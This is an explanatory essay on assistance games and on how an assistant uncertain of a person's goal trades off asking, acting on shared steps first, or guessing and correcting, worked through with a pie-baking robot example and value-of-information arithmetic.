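# Ask first, act robustly first, or guess and correct: how an assistant should proceed when it does not know the objective

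## What does it mean for an assistant not to know the objective?

An assistant does not know the objective when several goals fit everything it has heard and seen, and it has to act anyway. For example, Alice might tell her household robot to bake a pie without saying which kind. The robot can bake, but it cannot tell whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry.

The assistant can proceed in three ways. It can ask first, putting the question to Alice before doing any work. It can act robustly first, doing the steps that every pie needs and asking about the filling when it has to choose one. Or it can guess and correct, baking the pie Alice most likely wants and changing it if she objects.

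Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, described nearly the same three options for a program that helps someone at a computer. The program can ask questions that reveal the goal, help with the likeliest goals, or take actions that serve many possible goals at once. They thought asking was often difficult because people and computers lacked a common language, but that objection is weaker now that software can hold a conversation. Comparing the three strategies properly requires a way to score results and a way to quantify the assistant's uncertainty.

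### Rewards and beliefs

A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet the person's objective. Suppose the pie Alice wants scores 10 and any other pie scores 0. The robot knows this but not which pie she wants, so it has three *candidate rewards*, the reward functions it thinks she might have. One gives the 10 to apple, one to blueberry, and one to cherry. Researchers usually write θ (theta) for the label that identifies a candidate.

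A candidate objective can be much more complex than a choice of filling. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There, θ is the complete plan of the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. The researchers suggest that in a programming task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

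The robot's *belief* is the list of probabilities it gives to the candidate rewards. Its starting belief is its prior. When evidence comes in, the robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's old probability by how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were the true reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts by giving each of the three fillings probability one third, then notices a bag of apples on the counter. People buy apples for many reasons, so the bag proves little. Say Alice would leave a bag of apples out with probability 0.6 if she wanted an apple pie, and 0.2 if she wanted either of the others.

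| Filling | Belief before | Chance of the bag if Alice wants this filling | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.6 |
| Blueberry | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Cherry | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.333, and dividing by that total gives the last column. Apple is now the favourite, at 60%.

The update is accurate only if the numbers in the third column correctly describe how Alice behaves. If she always keeps apples in the house, the three chances are equal and seeing the bag does not change the robot's beliefs. Bayes' rule also cannot raise a prior probability of zero, so if Alice wants pecan and the robot left it out of its candidates, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to pecan.

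### The assistance game

So far Alice is just a source of clues. An *assistance game* is a model in which person and assistant both act, and share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work follows, with these parts:

- a set of states *S*, here the possible conditions of the kitchen;
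- two sets of actions, one for the person (H) and one for the robot (R);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of reward parameters and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which scores a state and a pair of actions under each θ;
- a prior over starting states and values of θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

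Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both see the current state, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward. They do well to the extent that they make this quantity large:

*J* = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ) ]

that is, the expected total of discounted rewards.

This definition doesn't require the robot to ask anything. Asking a question is an action like any other, and a good plan includes it only if the answer is expected to raise the total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither aim appears in the definition.

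The model makes strong assumptions. Alice knows exactly what she wants, and θ stays fixed for the whole game. Both players also know the prior, so either can work out what the robot currently believes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit. Few people could work out the beliefs of a real household machine. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described the real situation as one with many people, changing rewards and missing information everywhere, and he called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. The model can still be used to compare the three strategies on one scale, even if it isn't a design for a robot.

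### From two players to one

Two-player games are awkward to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's. A common approach is to fix a model of the person, a rule π(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ) that gives the probability of each action Alice might take in each state, for each filling she might want. The robot can then treat Alice as part of its environment, like the oven, rather than as a second decision-maker, except that her behaviour depends on which filling she wants, which the robot cannot see.

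The remaining problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some known probability. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see all of the state and has to infer the rest from clues. In the pie example, the full state is the condition of the kitchen together with the filling Alice wants. The robot can see the kitchen but not which filling she wants, which never changes. Everything Alice does is a clue to it. If the kitchen can be in 100 conditions and there are three fillings, the POMDP has 300 states.

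After each of Alice's actions the robot updates its belief *b* in the same way as with the apples:

new *b*(θ) ∝ old *b*(θ) × π(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ)

To choose well, the robot then needs only the state of the kitchen and this belief, not the rest of the history. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to earlier work by Rohin Shah and co-authors.

The reduction means that asking, taking a step that suits every candidate objective, and acting on a guess are all moves in one planning problem. *J* scores each plan in the same units, and the best plan may well mix these moves.

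The drawback is that the assistant's conclusions now depend entirely on its model of the person. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Suppose Alice knows that the robot is watching and puts the apples out as a hint. Then the chance of seeing the bag is close to 1 if she wants apple and close to 0 otherwise, so the same bag that moved the robot's belief to 60% now makes it nearly certain that she wants apple. A robot with the wrong model of Alice would misread her whether or not she was hinting.

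### Where the model comes from

The framework's two main sources disagree about whether the person is part of the environment or a player. Fern and co-workers had a decision-theoretic account of assistance by 2007. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives its mature form and defines the hidden-goal Markov decision process. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a list of dishes to cook, and an assistant sees the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. The person's policy is a fixed input and need not be a good one. Because the policy is fixed and only the goal is hidden, the model is a POMDP from the outset.

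Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, which means that no efficient general method is known. They added that the cases behind the proof are peculiar, since the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. In a kitchen, a person's actions reveal the goal earlier.

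Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player in the game. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function by watching someone act. The older technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. A small example in their paper, about office supplies, shows how this assumption can lead to a worse outcome.

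A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items. The robot moves second and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she considers only her own move, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that assumes she chose this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own move and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

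Fern's model can't represent that choice, because the person's policy is fixed before the assistant starts planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the full two-player game reduces to a POMDP in which one imaginary coordinator picks policies for both the person and the assistant. The number of states in this POMDP is the number of world states times the number of possible reward parameters, which is far smaller than for cooperative games in general.

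"Assistance game" later became the common name for both lines of work. Most early studies were small, with around ten candidate rewards or fewer, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. Theoretical work continues in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person and an assistant who play the game repeatedly, and measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

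### Learning first, acting afterwards

The office-supplies example restricts the robot to learning during the first move and acting during the second. The general form of this is *two-phase reward learning*, in which a system first learns the reward from the person and then acts on the result. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and co-authors, compares this approach with assistance, and Shah explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL. In the first phase, the system interacts with the person and forms a guess about the reward, which may be a belief over many possible rewards rather than a single answer. It passes this to a second module, which cannot ask the person anything and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that belief.

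Shah proves that two-phase reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with the two phases imposed on it. An assistance robot could always choose to behave like the two-phase system, so in theory it can never do worse if the game is solved exactly. Unlike the two-phase system, it can also plan around answers it does not have yet, for example by making the crust before Alice is home to pick a filling.

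An assistant sometimes gains nothing from being free to mix learning with acting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that, in an efficient solution to a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, the user may communicate the reward parameters to the agent at the start, after which both optimise a known reward. If Alice is in the kitchen and can answer in one word, the assistant can ask first and then act. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) covers the opposite extreme, where the agent can learn nothing about the true reward until a later time, when the reward is fully revealed. An assistant that had to learn before acting would stay idle until then.

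Two-phase reward learning is easy to confuse with asking first, but a two-phase robot cannot ask more questions once its learning phase ends. A robot that asks first has only chosen when to ask, so it can still go back to Alice if the cherries turn out to be mouldy.

People also confuse how a system is trained with how it behaves once it is running. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of tuning chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, involves learning a reward, so it sounds like the two-phase approach. Shah distinguishes training from behavior, noting that a developer can use human feedback to train a system that asks questions in the middle of a task or one that never does. Training can still affect behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. But the comparison of the three strategies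 is about how the running system behaves, however it was trained.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision that follows it, before the cost of asking. To compute it, take the expected value of the best action after the answer and subtract the value of the best action now:

VOI = Σₒ P(*o*) · maxₐ E[*R*(*a*) | *o*] − maxₐ E[*R*(*a*)]

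where *o* runs over the possible answers and *a* over the things the robot could do next.

With three equally likely fillings, any pie the robot picks now has a one in three chance of being right, so its expected score is 10 × 1/3 = 3.33. If the robot asks first and gets a truthful answer, it bakes the right pie and scores 10. The value of information is the difference, 10 − 3.33 = 6.67. If the robot has already seen the bag of apples, its best guess has an expected score of 6, so the question is worth only 4.

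The formula also covers weak evidence. The robot has a one-in-three chance of finding the bag on the counter. If it does, its best pie is worth 6. If it doesn't, its belief in apple drops to 0.2, blueberry and cherry rise to 0.4 each, and its best pie is worth 4. The average is 4.67, so looking at the counter is worth 1.33, a fifth of what a straight answer is worth.

By this measure, information is never worth less than zero, because a robot that reasons correctly can always act as it would have without it. It is worth exactly zero when every possible answer would leave the robot baking the same pie. The overview *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) lists expected value of information and entropy-based selection as two common ways to pick questions. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. A robot that uses entropy instead picks the question it expects to narrow its belief the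 most, even if the answer would not change anything it is about to do.

The formula does not specify when the robot should ask. Alice's answer adds the same 6.67 to the choice of filling as long as she replies before the robot has to make that choice.

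## Why does the pie-baking robot make the crust before it asks?

The pie-baking robot is an example from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper by Shah and nine co-authors. In the paper's version, Alice is at the office and the robot cannot reach her. Any filling it guesses will probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three pies. So the robot plans to make the crust, wait until Alice gets home, ask her which filling she wants, and add it.

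Making the crust is a *reward-robust step*, an action that belongs to a good plan under every candidate reward. Adding the filling is the *commitment point*, the first step where the best action differs between candidate rewards. A robot that starts with reward-robust steps asks when it reaches the commitment point.

The robot makes the crust while Alice is out so that she gets the right pie with a shorter wait. If it sat idle until she came home and then asked her, she would get the right pie but would have to wait for the crust as well. If it baked a whole pie during the afternoon, the pie would be ready when she walked in but would probably have the wrong filling. Making the crust first is better than sitting idle only if she would rather eat sooner.

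A robot that intended to guess would also start with the crust, because that is how one makes a pie, so we can learn little about the robot's reasoning from the crust alone. Unlike a guessing robot, the assistant stops when the crust is finished and leaves the fruit in the cupboard. Stopping makes sense only because it expects to know more in a few hours.

### Planning around an answer that has not come yet

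A two-phase reward learner has no reason to stop before choosing a filling, because its planning module cannot ask Alice anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot in this position. Once it acts alone, it gets no more evidence about the reward, so it maximises the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by its belief. If three fillings are equally likely to be Alice's favourite, each pie's expected reward is a third of the reward for her favourite. The robot gains nothing by waiting, so it picks a filling and finishes the pie.

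An assistant with a finished crust compares the value of information in Alice's answer with what it would lose by waiting for it. A two-phase planner could make the same comparison, but no action available to it would get the answer.

A system that finishes learning before it starts acting can't follow the plan Shah describes, in which the robot acts, learns, and then acts again. Changing when the learning phase happens doesn't help. If it happens while Alice is at the office, the robot learns nothing and has to guess. If the designer delays it until she comes home, the robot gets a good answer but only then starts on the crust.

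Making the planner more cautious does not help either. On TalkRL, Shah pointed out that a system which learns a reward and then acts on it could maximise the worst case, or a low percentile, instead of the average. If Alice would find the wrong pie worse than no pie, a worst-case planner would make the crust and leave the fruit alone, just as the assistant does while she is out. But when she came home, it would leave the crust empty and not ask her anything, because asking is not one of its actions.

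### Reward learning as an assistance game with extra rules

Shah et al. prove that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game restricted by two conditions. The game must be *two-phase*, meaning that all communication comes before the robot does any work. It must also be *communicative*, meaning that the person's moves only convey information and do not change the world or earn reward.

A reward-learning problem can be turned into a game in which the robot's first moves are questions and the person's first moves are answers. The kitchen stays as it is while they talk, and the person has nothing to do while the robot bakes. Splitting this game where the talking stops turns it back into a reward-learning problem, with a learning phase before the split and an acting phase after it. Every strategy in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same expected reward.

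The two-phase condition rules out making the crust, asking, and then adding the filling. The communicative condition rules out a person who does part of the work herself. A game can break either rule without breaking the other:

| Situation | Does all the learning come before the robot's work? | Do the person's moves only convey information? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers a list of questions, then the robot bakes alone | Yes | Yes |
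| In the office-supplies game, the person makes two items and then the robot makes its batch | Yes | No, because her items count towards the reward |
| The robot makes the crust, then asks Alice about the filling | No | Yes |
| The robot fetches a bowl while Alice collects ingredients | No | No |

Only the first row is reward learning. Shah also puts inverse reinforcement learning in that category. In the usual setup, a person demonstrates the whole task, often by operating the robot remotely, and the robot later does the task in a separate episode. The demonstration changes a kitchen, but the robot's own attempt starts afresh, so only the information carries over.

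### What the other two advantages add

Shah and his co-authors claim three advantages for assistance. One is planning around future answers, and another is that an assistant can ask only questions that matter for what it is going to do. In the interview, Shah imagined a new household robot that sets out to learn its owner's reward function. It reasonably asks what time she likes to have dinner. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house if she ever wanted to paint it, then where she would hide if aliens came from Mars, and she wonders, "why are you asking me this?"

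Each of these answers would tell the robot something about her reward function. The questions are silly because the situations they concern will probably never come up. In the reward-learning setup, the part of the system that plans actions predicts which situations will come up, but those predictions don't reach the part that asks questions. An assistant plans and asks questions together, so it can wait to ask about Martians until a landing looks likely.

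A reward learner could avoid some of these needless questions if its designer told the learning module which situations the robot is likely to meet. It would then skip house paint and Martians, but it could not come back to a question it had skipped. Suppose the cherries might turn out to be mouldy. A two-phase robot has to ask for Alice's second choice in advance, and her third in case the blueberries have also gone off. With three fillings this amounts to asking for a ranking, which she might not mind. In a household where hundreds of things can go wrong, the robot has to ask hundreds of questions, most of which will never matter, or risk acting without the answers. An assistant asks for the second choice when it opens the bag and finds mould. Much of its advantage here, like that of the crust plan, therefore comes from being able to put off a question until it knows it needs the answer.

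The remaining advantage is that an assistant can learn by watching the person go about her day. In Shah's example, the robot sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch her bake from start to finish and help the next time, but it couldn't help with the pie she was making.

Only planning around future answers directly supports acting robustly first. The argument about relevance supports asking fewer questions and asking them later, but a robot could do that and still do nothing useful in the meantime. Watching Alice is another way to get information, and it may make asking unnecessary.

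The crust example supports acting robustly first only because Alice is unreachable at the start, so asking first would mean waiting. If she were in the kitchen and could answer in a second, she would get the same pie at practically the same time either way, and the example would give no reason to prefer either order. It does show that an assistant can choose the order, while a two-phase learner has to ask first.

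### Would a second round of questions be enough?

An obvious fix is to let the robot ask again. People suggested this often enough that Shah and his co-authors named it *interactive reward learning* and set out to show why it fails. The learning and planning modules stay separate but take turns, so the system might learn for ten steps, act for ten, then learn for ten more. Shah didn't explain in the interview what goes wrong, but the pie example makes it fairly clear.

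Suppose the system starts while Alice is at the office. The learning module learns nothing on its first turn. The planning module then takes its ten steps as though no further answer would come, so it makes the crust and, if it has steps left, adds a filling. When the learning module gets another turn and Alice is home to say she wants cherry, an apple pie may already be in the oven. The robot succeeds only if its ten steps happen to run out between the crust and the filling. The learning module has a similar problem, because it doesn't know that the planning module is about to choose a filling and may use its turn to ask about house paint.

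To fix this, the designer would have to tell the planner that Alice will be available later and what she might answer, and let it wait for her. The planner would then take her future answers into account when choosing its present actions, which is the assistance calculation. The system would no longer be two-phase, even if one of its modules were still called a reward learner.

A critic could fairly reply that this makes the result partly a matter of definition. Nobody has to build a system that never asks again, and a reward learner that can plan its own later questions is an assistant by the paper's definition. I think the definition is still useful because it identifies what the planner needs to know, and a second chance to ask does not give the planner that knowledge.

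Another, much simpler repair is a fixed rule. The robot could do the steps that are best under every candidate reward, and ask Alice at the first step where the best action depends on the reward. It would then make the crust, wait, ask and add the filling, as in the published example, without looking ahead.

The rule fails when Alice's availability changes. Suppose she leaves home at nine and the crust takes until ten. A robot following the rule makes the crust first and then has nobody to ask. A robot that plans around future answers asks her before nine and then makes the crust. If she had already left, the same robot would make the crust first. It chooses the order each time by working out when it will need the answer and when it can get one.

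### From an optimal agent to a working robot

The host of TalkRL, a parent, said that the Martian question was the kind of thing a four-year-old would ask. Shah answered that the whole paper is about agents that are optimal for the mathematics it sets out, and that one would hope such an agent was more mature than a four-year-old. The paper considers only whether the optimal behaviour is what people want, and leaves aside how to obtain an optimal agent in practice.

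Shah said clearly that it would be hard to compute. The agent's belief in the pie example is only three numbers, but no computer could store the list of probabilities for the Minecraft houses, let alone update it. Laidlaw and colleagues name the intractable decision problem and the need for an accurate model of the user as the two obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only what the person does. These would be more useful to a robot that bakes for Alice every week than to one that bakes only one pie.

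Shah told TalkRL that there was plenty of research left to do on the mathematics, such as finding algorithms that optimise the game directly, but he did not plan to do it himself because he thought other work would have more effect. He still stood by the paper's recommendation that AI systems should combine learning what people want with acting on it, rather than first working out human values and then optimising for them. Because he separates what a system does from how a developer trains it, the recommendation doesn't require anyone to solve the game exactly. A developer could train a robot on human feedback until it reliably made the crust and then asked.

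The user model matters even for a single pie, because the plan depends on Alice giving a useful answer. According to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, earlier models of assistance, including the one by Shah and his co-authors, can allow for a person's biases only if the assistant knows about them in advance. Suppose Alice is tired, and when she's tired she accepts the first option she hears half the time, whatever she wants. The robot offers apple, blueberry or cherry, and she says apple. She would always say that if she wanted apple, and half the time if she wanted blueberry or cherry. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants apple rises from one third to only one half. A robot that knew about this habit could ask her an open question instead. A robot that didn't would treat the answer as settled and bake the wrong pie half the time.

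The proposed remedy is to treat the person's biases as unknown too. The assistant keeps a belief about how she tends to err as well as about what she wants, and it uses both when it plans. This makes the assistant harder to fool, but it also gives it more possibilities to track, which was already the main difficulty in computing the optimal plan.

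## How do the three strategies compare in a worked example?

The published pie example has no numbers, so a reader cannot tell how much Alice gains from the early crust or when a guess would serve her better. The figures below are invented, and different figures would give different winners, so the thresholds matter more than the scores.

- The pie Alice wants is worth 10 to her.
- Each step until that pie is ready costs 0.5.
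- A question costs her 1. Answering it takes one step, during which the robot does nothing else.
- The crust takes 3 steps, and filling and baking take another 2.
- Alice is out for the first 3 steps and can answer from step 4.

The robot initially considers apple, blueberry and cherry equally likely. Each score is the expected total reward *J* from the assistance game. Rewards are not discounted, because the penalty for each step already makes a late pie worth less.

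The closest published model to this kitchen example is in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), where software agents work for a person who is only available some of the time. Each agent has some work that doesn't depend on the missing information. The model penalizes each period of delay and each question. An agent can look for the answer in old records, but it can't finish a job on a guess, so the model covers only two of the three strategies.

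### Asking first against acting robustly first

If the robot asks first, it does nothing for the 3 steps when Alice is out, asks at step 4, and then needs 5 steps to make the whole pie. The pie is ready after 9 steps and scores 10 − 4.5 − 1 = 4.5. If the robot acts robustly first, it makes the crust during those 3 steps, asks at step 4, then fills and bakes the pie. The pie is ready after 6 steps and scores 10 − 3 − 1 = 6.

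To see where the gap of 1.5 comes from, let *W* be the number of steps before Alice can answer, *K* the steps the crust takes, *F* the steps for filling and baking, *c* the cost of a step and *q* the cost of a question. Then:

Ask first: 10 − *c*(*W* + 1 + *K* + *F*) − *q*

Act robustly first: 10 − *c*(max(*W*, *K*) + 1 + *F*) − *q*

Gap: *c*(*W* + *K* − max(*W*, *K*)) = *c* × min(*W*, *K*)

Both robots do the same work and ask the same question, so their scores differ only because the second robot makes the crust while it waits for Alice. The gap is the penalty per step times the smaller of the waiting time and the crust time, here 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If Alice is in the room, there is no wait and both robots score 6. If she is out for 20 steps, the gap is still 1.5 because the crust takes only 3 steps.

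Alice may not care about delay while she is at the office. Counting delay only from when she gets home adds 1.5 to both scores, so the gap between them stays the same.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes Alice stays home once she is home. Wang and colleagues instead give the person the same chance of being available in each period, regardless of whether she was available in the period before. Suppose Alice has a one in four chance of being free at each step. She is still first free at step 4 on average, and a robot that asks first still averages 4.5. But a robot that makes the crust before trying to ask also averages 4.5, because it may miss her while rolling out the dough, and its average wait after that is as long as it was at the start.

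The remedy is to leave the question where Alice will see it and start on the crust at once. The chance that she has not answered by the end of step 3 is 0.75³, or 0.42, and if she hasn't, the robot waits 4 more steps on average. The pie is ready after 3 + 0.42 × 4 + 2 = 6.69 steps on average and scores 5.66. The robot asks before doing any work, as in asking first, and makes the crust while it waits, as in acting robustly first.

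Wang and colleagues similarly prove that, in their setting, there is always a best policy in which an agent does any remaining independent work unless it is searching for the answer. They also show that having more independent work can be a reason to ask sooner, since the person can reply while the agent is busy. The same is true in the kitchen if Alice is in the room and the robot can listen while it kneads. Asking at the start then produces a pie in 5 steps and scores 6.5, while waiting to ask until the crust is done scores 6.

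The other quantity in the formula, the amount of shared work, varies a great deal from job to job. If the crust took 1 step and the filling and baking 4, the gap would shrink to 0.5. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the general point as a bound on what a late answer can be worth:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions taken by time *t* that depended on the missing information. It is zero while the assistant makes the crust, so the bound allows an answer at step 4 to be as useful for choosing the filling as an answer at step 1.

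They also measured the decay by giving AI agents the missing information at set points in a task. On one group of short tool-using tasks, where success meant that any of three attempts worked, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time. Those that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded 50% of the time, and those that never learned it succeeded 40% of the time. These results may make shared work look scarcer than it is. The agents had no way to ask and nobody told them to stick to safe steps, so part of the loss probably comes from working on a wrong guess.

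### Guessing, with dear corrections and cheap ones

A robot that guesses picks a filling and bakes the pie without asking a question. If it picked the right filling, the pie is ready after 5 steps and scores 7.5, the highest score any plan can get in this kitchen.

If the robot picked the wrong filling, Alice sees the pie and says which one she wanted. Suppose first that the robot has to redo the whole pie. It loses 5 points for the 10 steps until the right pie is ready, 1 for the correction and 2 for the wasted ingredients, so the score is 10 − 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. With three equally likely fillings, the robot guesses right one time in three, so its average score is (7.5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.83, which is worse than either of the other strategies.

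A better-informed robot would do better. If *p* is the probability that the guess is right, guessing beats acting robustly first when

7.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 6

which means *p* above about 0.73. The bag of apples on the counter moved the robot's belief in apple to 0.6, and at that level guessing averages 5.3. It would be a better plan than waiting for Alice with idle hands, but still not as good as making the crust and asking.

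In general, guessing is better than acting robustly first when *p* is above *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *G* is how much a right guess gains by comparison and *L* is how much a wrong guess loses. Here *G* is 1.5, the penalty for a question plus the step it takes, and *L* is 4.

Now suppose the robot can correct a wrong guess by lifting the filling out and keeping the crust, with no waste. The correction takes 1 off the score and adds 2 steps, so the right pie is ready after 7 steps and scores 10 − 3.5 − 1 = 5.5. The average over three equally likely fillings rises to (7.5 + 5.5 + 5.5) / 3 = 6.17, slightly higher than the score for acting robustly first. *L* has fallen to 0.5, and guessing is now better whenever the guess has a probability above 0.25 of being right. The most likely of three fillings always has a probability of at least one third, so this robot should never ask.

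| Plan | Steps until the right pie is ready | Cost of delay | Other costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Act robustly first | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Guess, and be right | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Guess wrong, redo the whole pie | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Guess wrong, redo only the filling | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Alice's wishes, the robot's belief, and the question it can ask are the same in the last two rows. The better strategy changes because a mistake is easier to fix in the last row.

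At the other extreme, Alice may have no chance to correct anything, perhaps because the pie goes straight to a dinner party. A wrong guess then earns nothing and still loses 2.5 to delay, and the robot needs to be more than 85% sure before it skips the question. The clarify-or-commit rule in *Value of Information* (2026) fits this case. An agent keeps asking while the expected gain from the best question exceeds the penalty for asking it, then commits to a final action. Here the gain from asking is 10(1 − *p*) and the total penalty is 1.5, which gives the same 85% threshold.

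Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally made this assumption, that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. They include a possible correction in the value of acting, so a guess is worth its immediate expected reward, plus the expected reward of trying again after the correction, minus the penalty for the correction. This calculation puts the 5.5 and the 2 into the averages above and lowers the threshold for guessing in this kitchen from 85% to 73% or 25%.

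Guessing's narrow win depends on two assumptions: that a correction takes no time, while an answer takes a step, and that Alice says what she wanted when she corrects the robot. If a correction also takes a step, the 73% threshold rises to 75% and the threshold for easy corrections rises from 25% to 40%, so guessing among three options is no longer worthwhile. If Alice says only "not that one", the robot has to guess again. Even with easy corrections, its three possible scores are then 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, which average 5.5, below the 6 for making the crust and asking.

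Guessing compares better with stopping when Alice is away longer. If she is out for *W* steps, where *W* is 5 or more, the robot that stops at the crust scores 7.5 − 0.5*W*. A right guess still scores 7.5, because the pie is ready when she returns, and a wrong guess that requires a whole new pie scores 4.5 − 0.5*W*. At *W* = 8, guessing scores higher on average than stopping if the guess is right more than 43% of the time. Beyond 12 steps, this is true even of a one-in-three guess. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* covers the limiting case, in which the expected time until the answer goes to infinity and the assistant can do no better than maximise the average of the candidate rewards, as a two-phase planner does.

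### When Alice may not want a pie

So far the crust has been useful whatever Alice says. Suppose there is a probability *z* that she wants no pie at all, because her guests have cancelled. The crust is then wasted, at a cost of 3, and there is no delay to charge for because she isn't waiting for anything. (This is more than the 2 charged for a pie with the wrong filling, on the theory that somebody will still eat some of a blueberry pie.) Both robots ask their question either way:

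Ask first: 4.5(1 − *z*) − *z*

Act robustly first: 6(1 − *z*) − 4*z*

The difference is 1.5 − 4.5*z*, so acting robustly first is better only while *z* is below one third. At *z* = 0.1 it is ahead by 1.05. At *z* = 0.5 it is behind by 0.75, so the robot should leave the flour alone until Alice comes home.

Strictly speaking, the crust stopped being a reward-robust step as soon as "no pie" joined the candidate rewards, however small *z* was. A robot that took only steps that suit every candidate reward would stop making crusts at *z* = 0.001 and give up almost 1.5 to guard against a very unlikely cancellation. The sums support a more sensible rule, that early work is worth doing when the time it saves, weighted by the chance that Alice wants it, exceeds the waste, weighted by the chance that she doesn't.

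The model of Wang and colleagues does not include this waste, because the independent work is always part of the finished job. Their result that an agent should keep busy depends on that assumption, so it would not hold for a robot that suspects the party is off.

### What each variable does

Each row of this table changes one variable and holds the others fixed. The thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but the directions of the effects follow from the formulas.

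| Variable | When it is small | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time before Alice can answer | Asking first ties with acting robustly first, and wins if she can answer while the robot works | Act robustly first. Beyond 12 steps, guess and correct wins even with three equal fillings and a full redo |
| Shared work (the crust) | Asking first ties with acting robustly first | Act robustly first, by up to the cost of the whole wait |
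| Confidence in the likeliest filling | Act robustly first | Guess and correct, above 0.73 if the whole pie has to be redone and above 0.25 if only the filling does |
| Cost of redoing a wrong guess | Guess and correct | Act robustly first |
| Chance that the shared work is wasted | Act robustly first | Ask first, above one third |

The table leaves out the penalty for asking a question because it affects the first two strategies equally, though it changes how the third compares with them. If the penalty for asking Alice a question were 3 instead of 1, acting robustly first would score 4, and a guess with the larger correction penalty would need to be right only 36% of the time. When one person has many assistants, the penalty may also depend on which other questions are waiting. Wang and colleagues show that when several agents share one person, no ranking of their questions that scores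 each agent separately is optimal, since one agent's question delays the answers to the others.

### Why the best policy is at least as good as all three

A robot doesn't have to use the same strategy in every situation. "Wait, ask, then bake", "make the crust, ask, then fill", and "bake apple and see what she says" are all policies available to it in the assistance game. An exact solution of the game has the highest expected reward of all available policies, so it does at least as well as each of these three and at least as well as a two-phase learner.

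It can also do strictly better by choosing among them according to what the robot sees. Suppose a wrong guess carries a moderate penalty of 2 extra steps, the correction, and wasted fruit worth 1. A wrong guess then scores 4.5, and guessing beats acting robustly first when the guess has a probability above one half of being right. Suppose also that the robot can look at the counter before it chooses a filling. One time in three it finds the bag of apples and assigns apple a probability of 0.6, so it bakes apple, which averages 6.3. The other two times its best guess has a probability of only 0.4 and would average 5.7, so it stops at the crust and asks, which scores 6.

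| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always ask first | 4.5 |
| Always guess the likeliest filling | 5.9 |
| Always act robustly first | 6 |
| Guess if the bag is there, otherwise make the crust and ask | 6.1 |

The gain over the best single strategy is only 0.1, which may not justify building a more sophisticated robot. The gain would be larger with stronger clues, or in a kitchen where the best strategy varied more from day to day.

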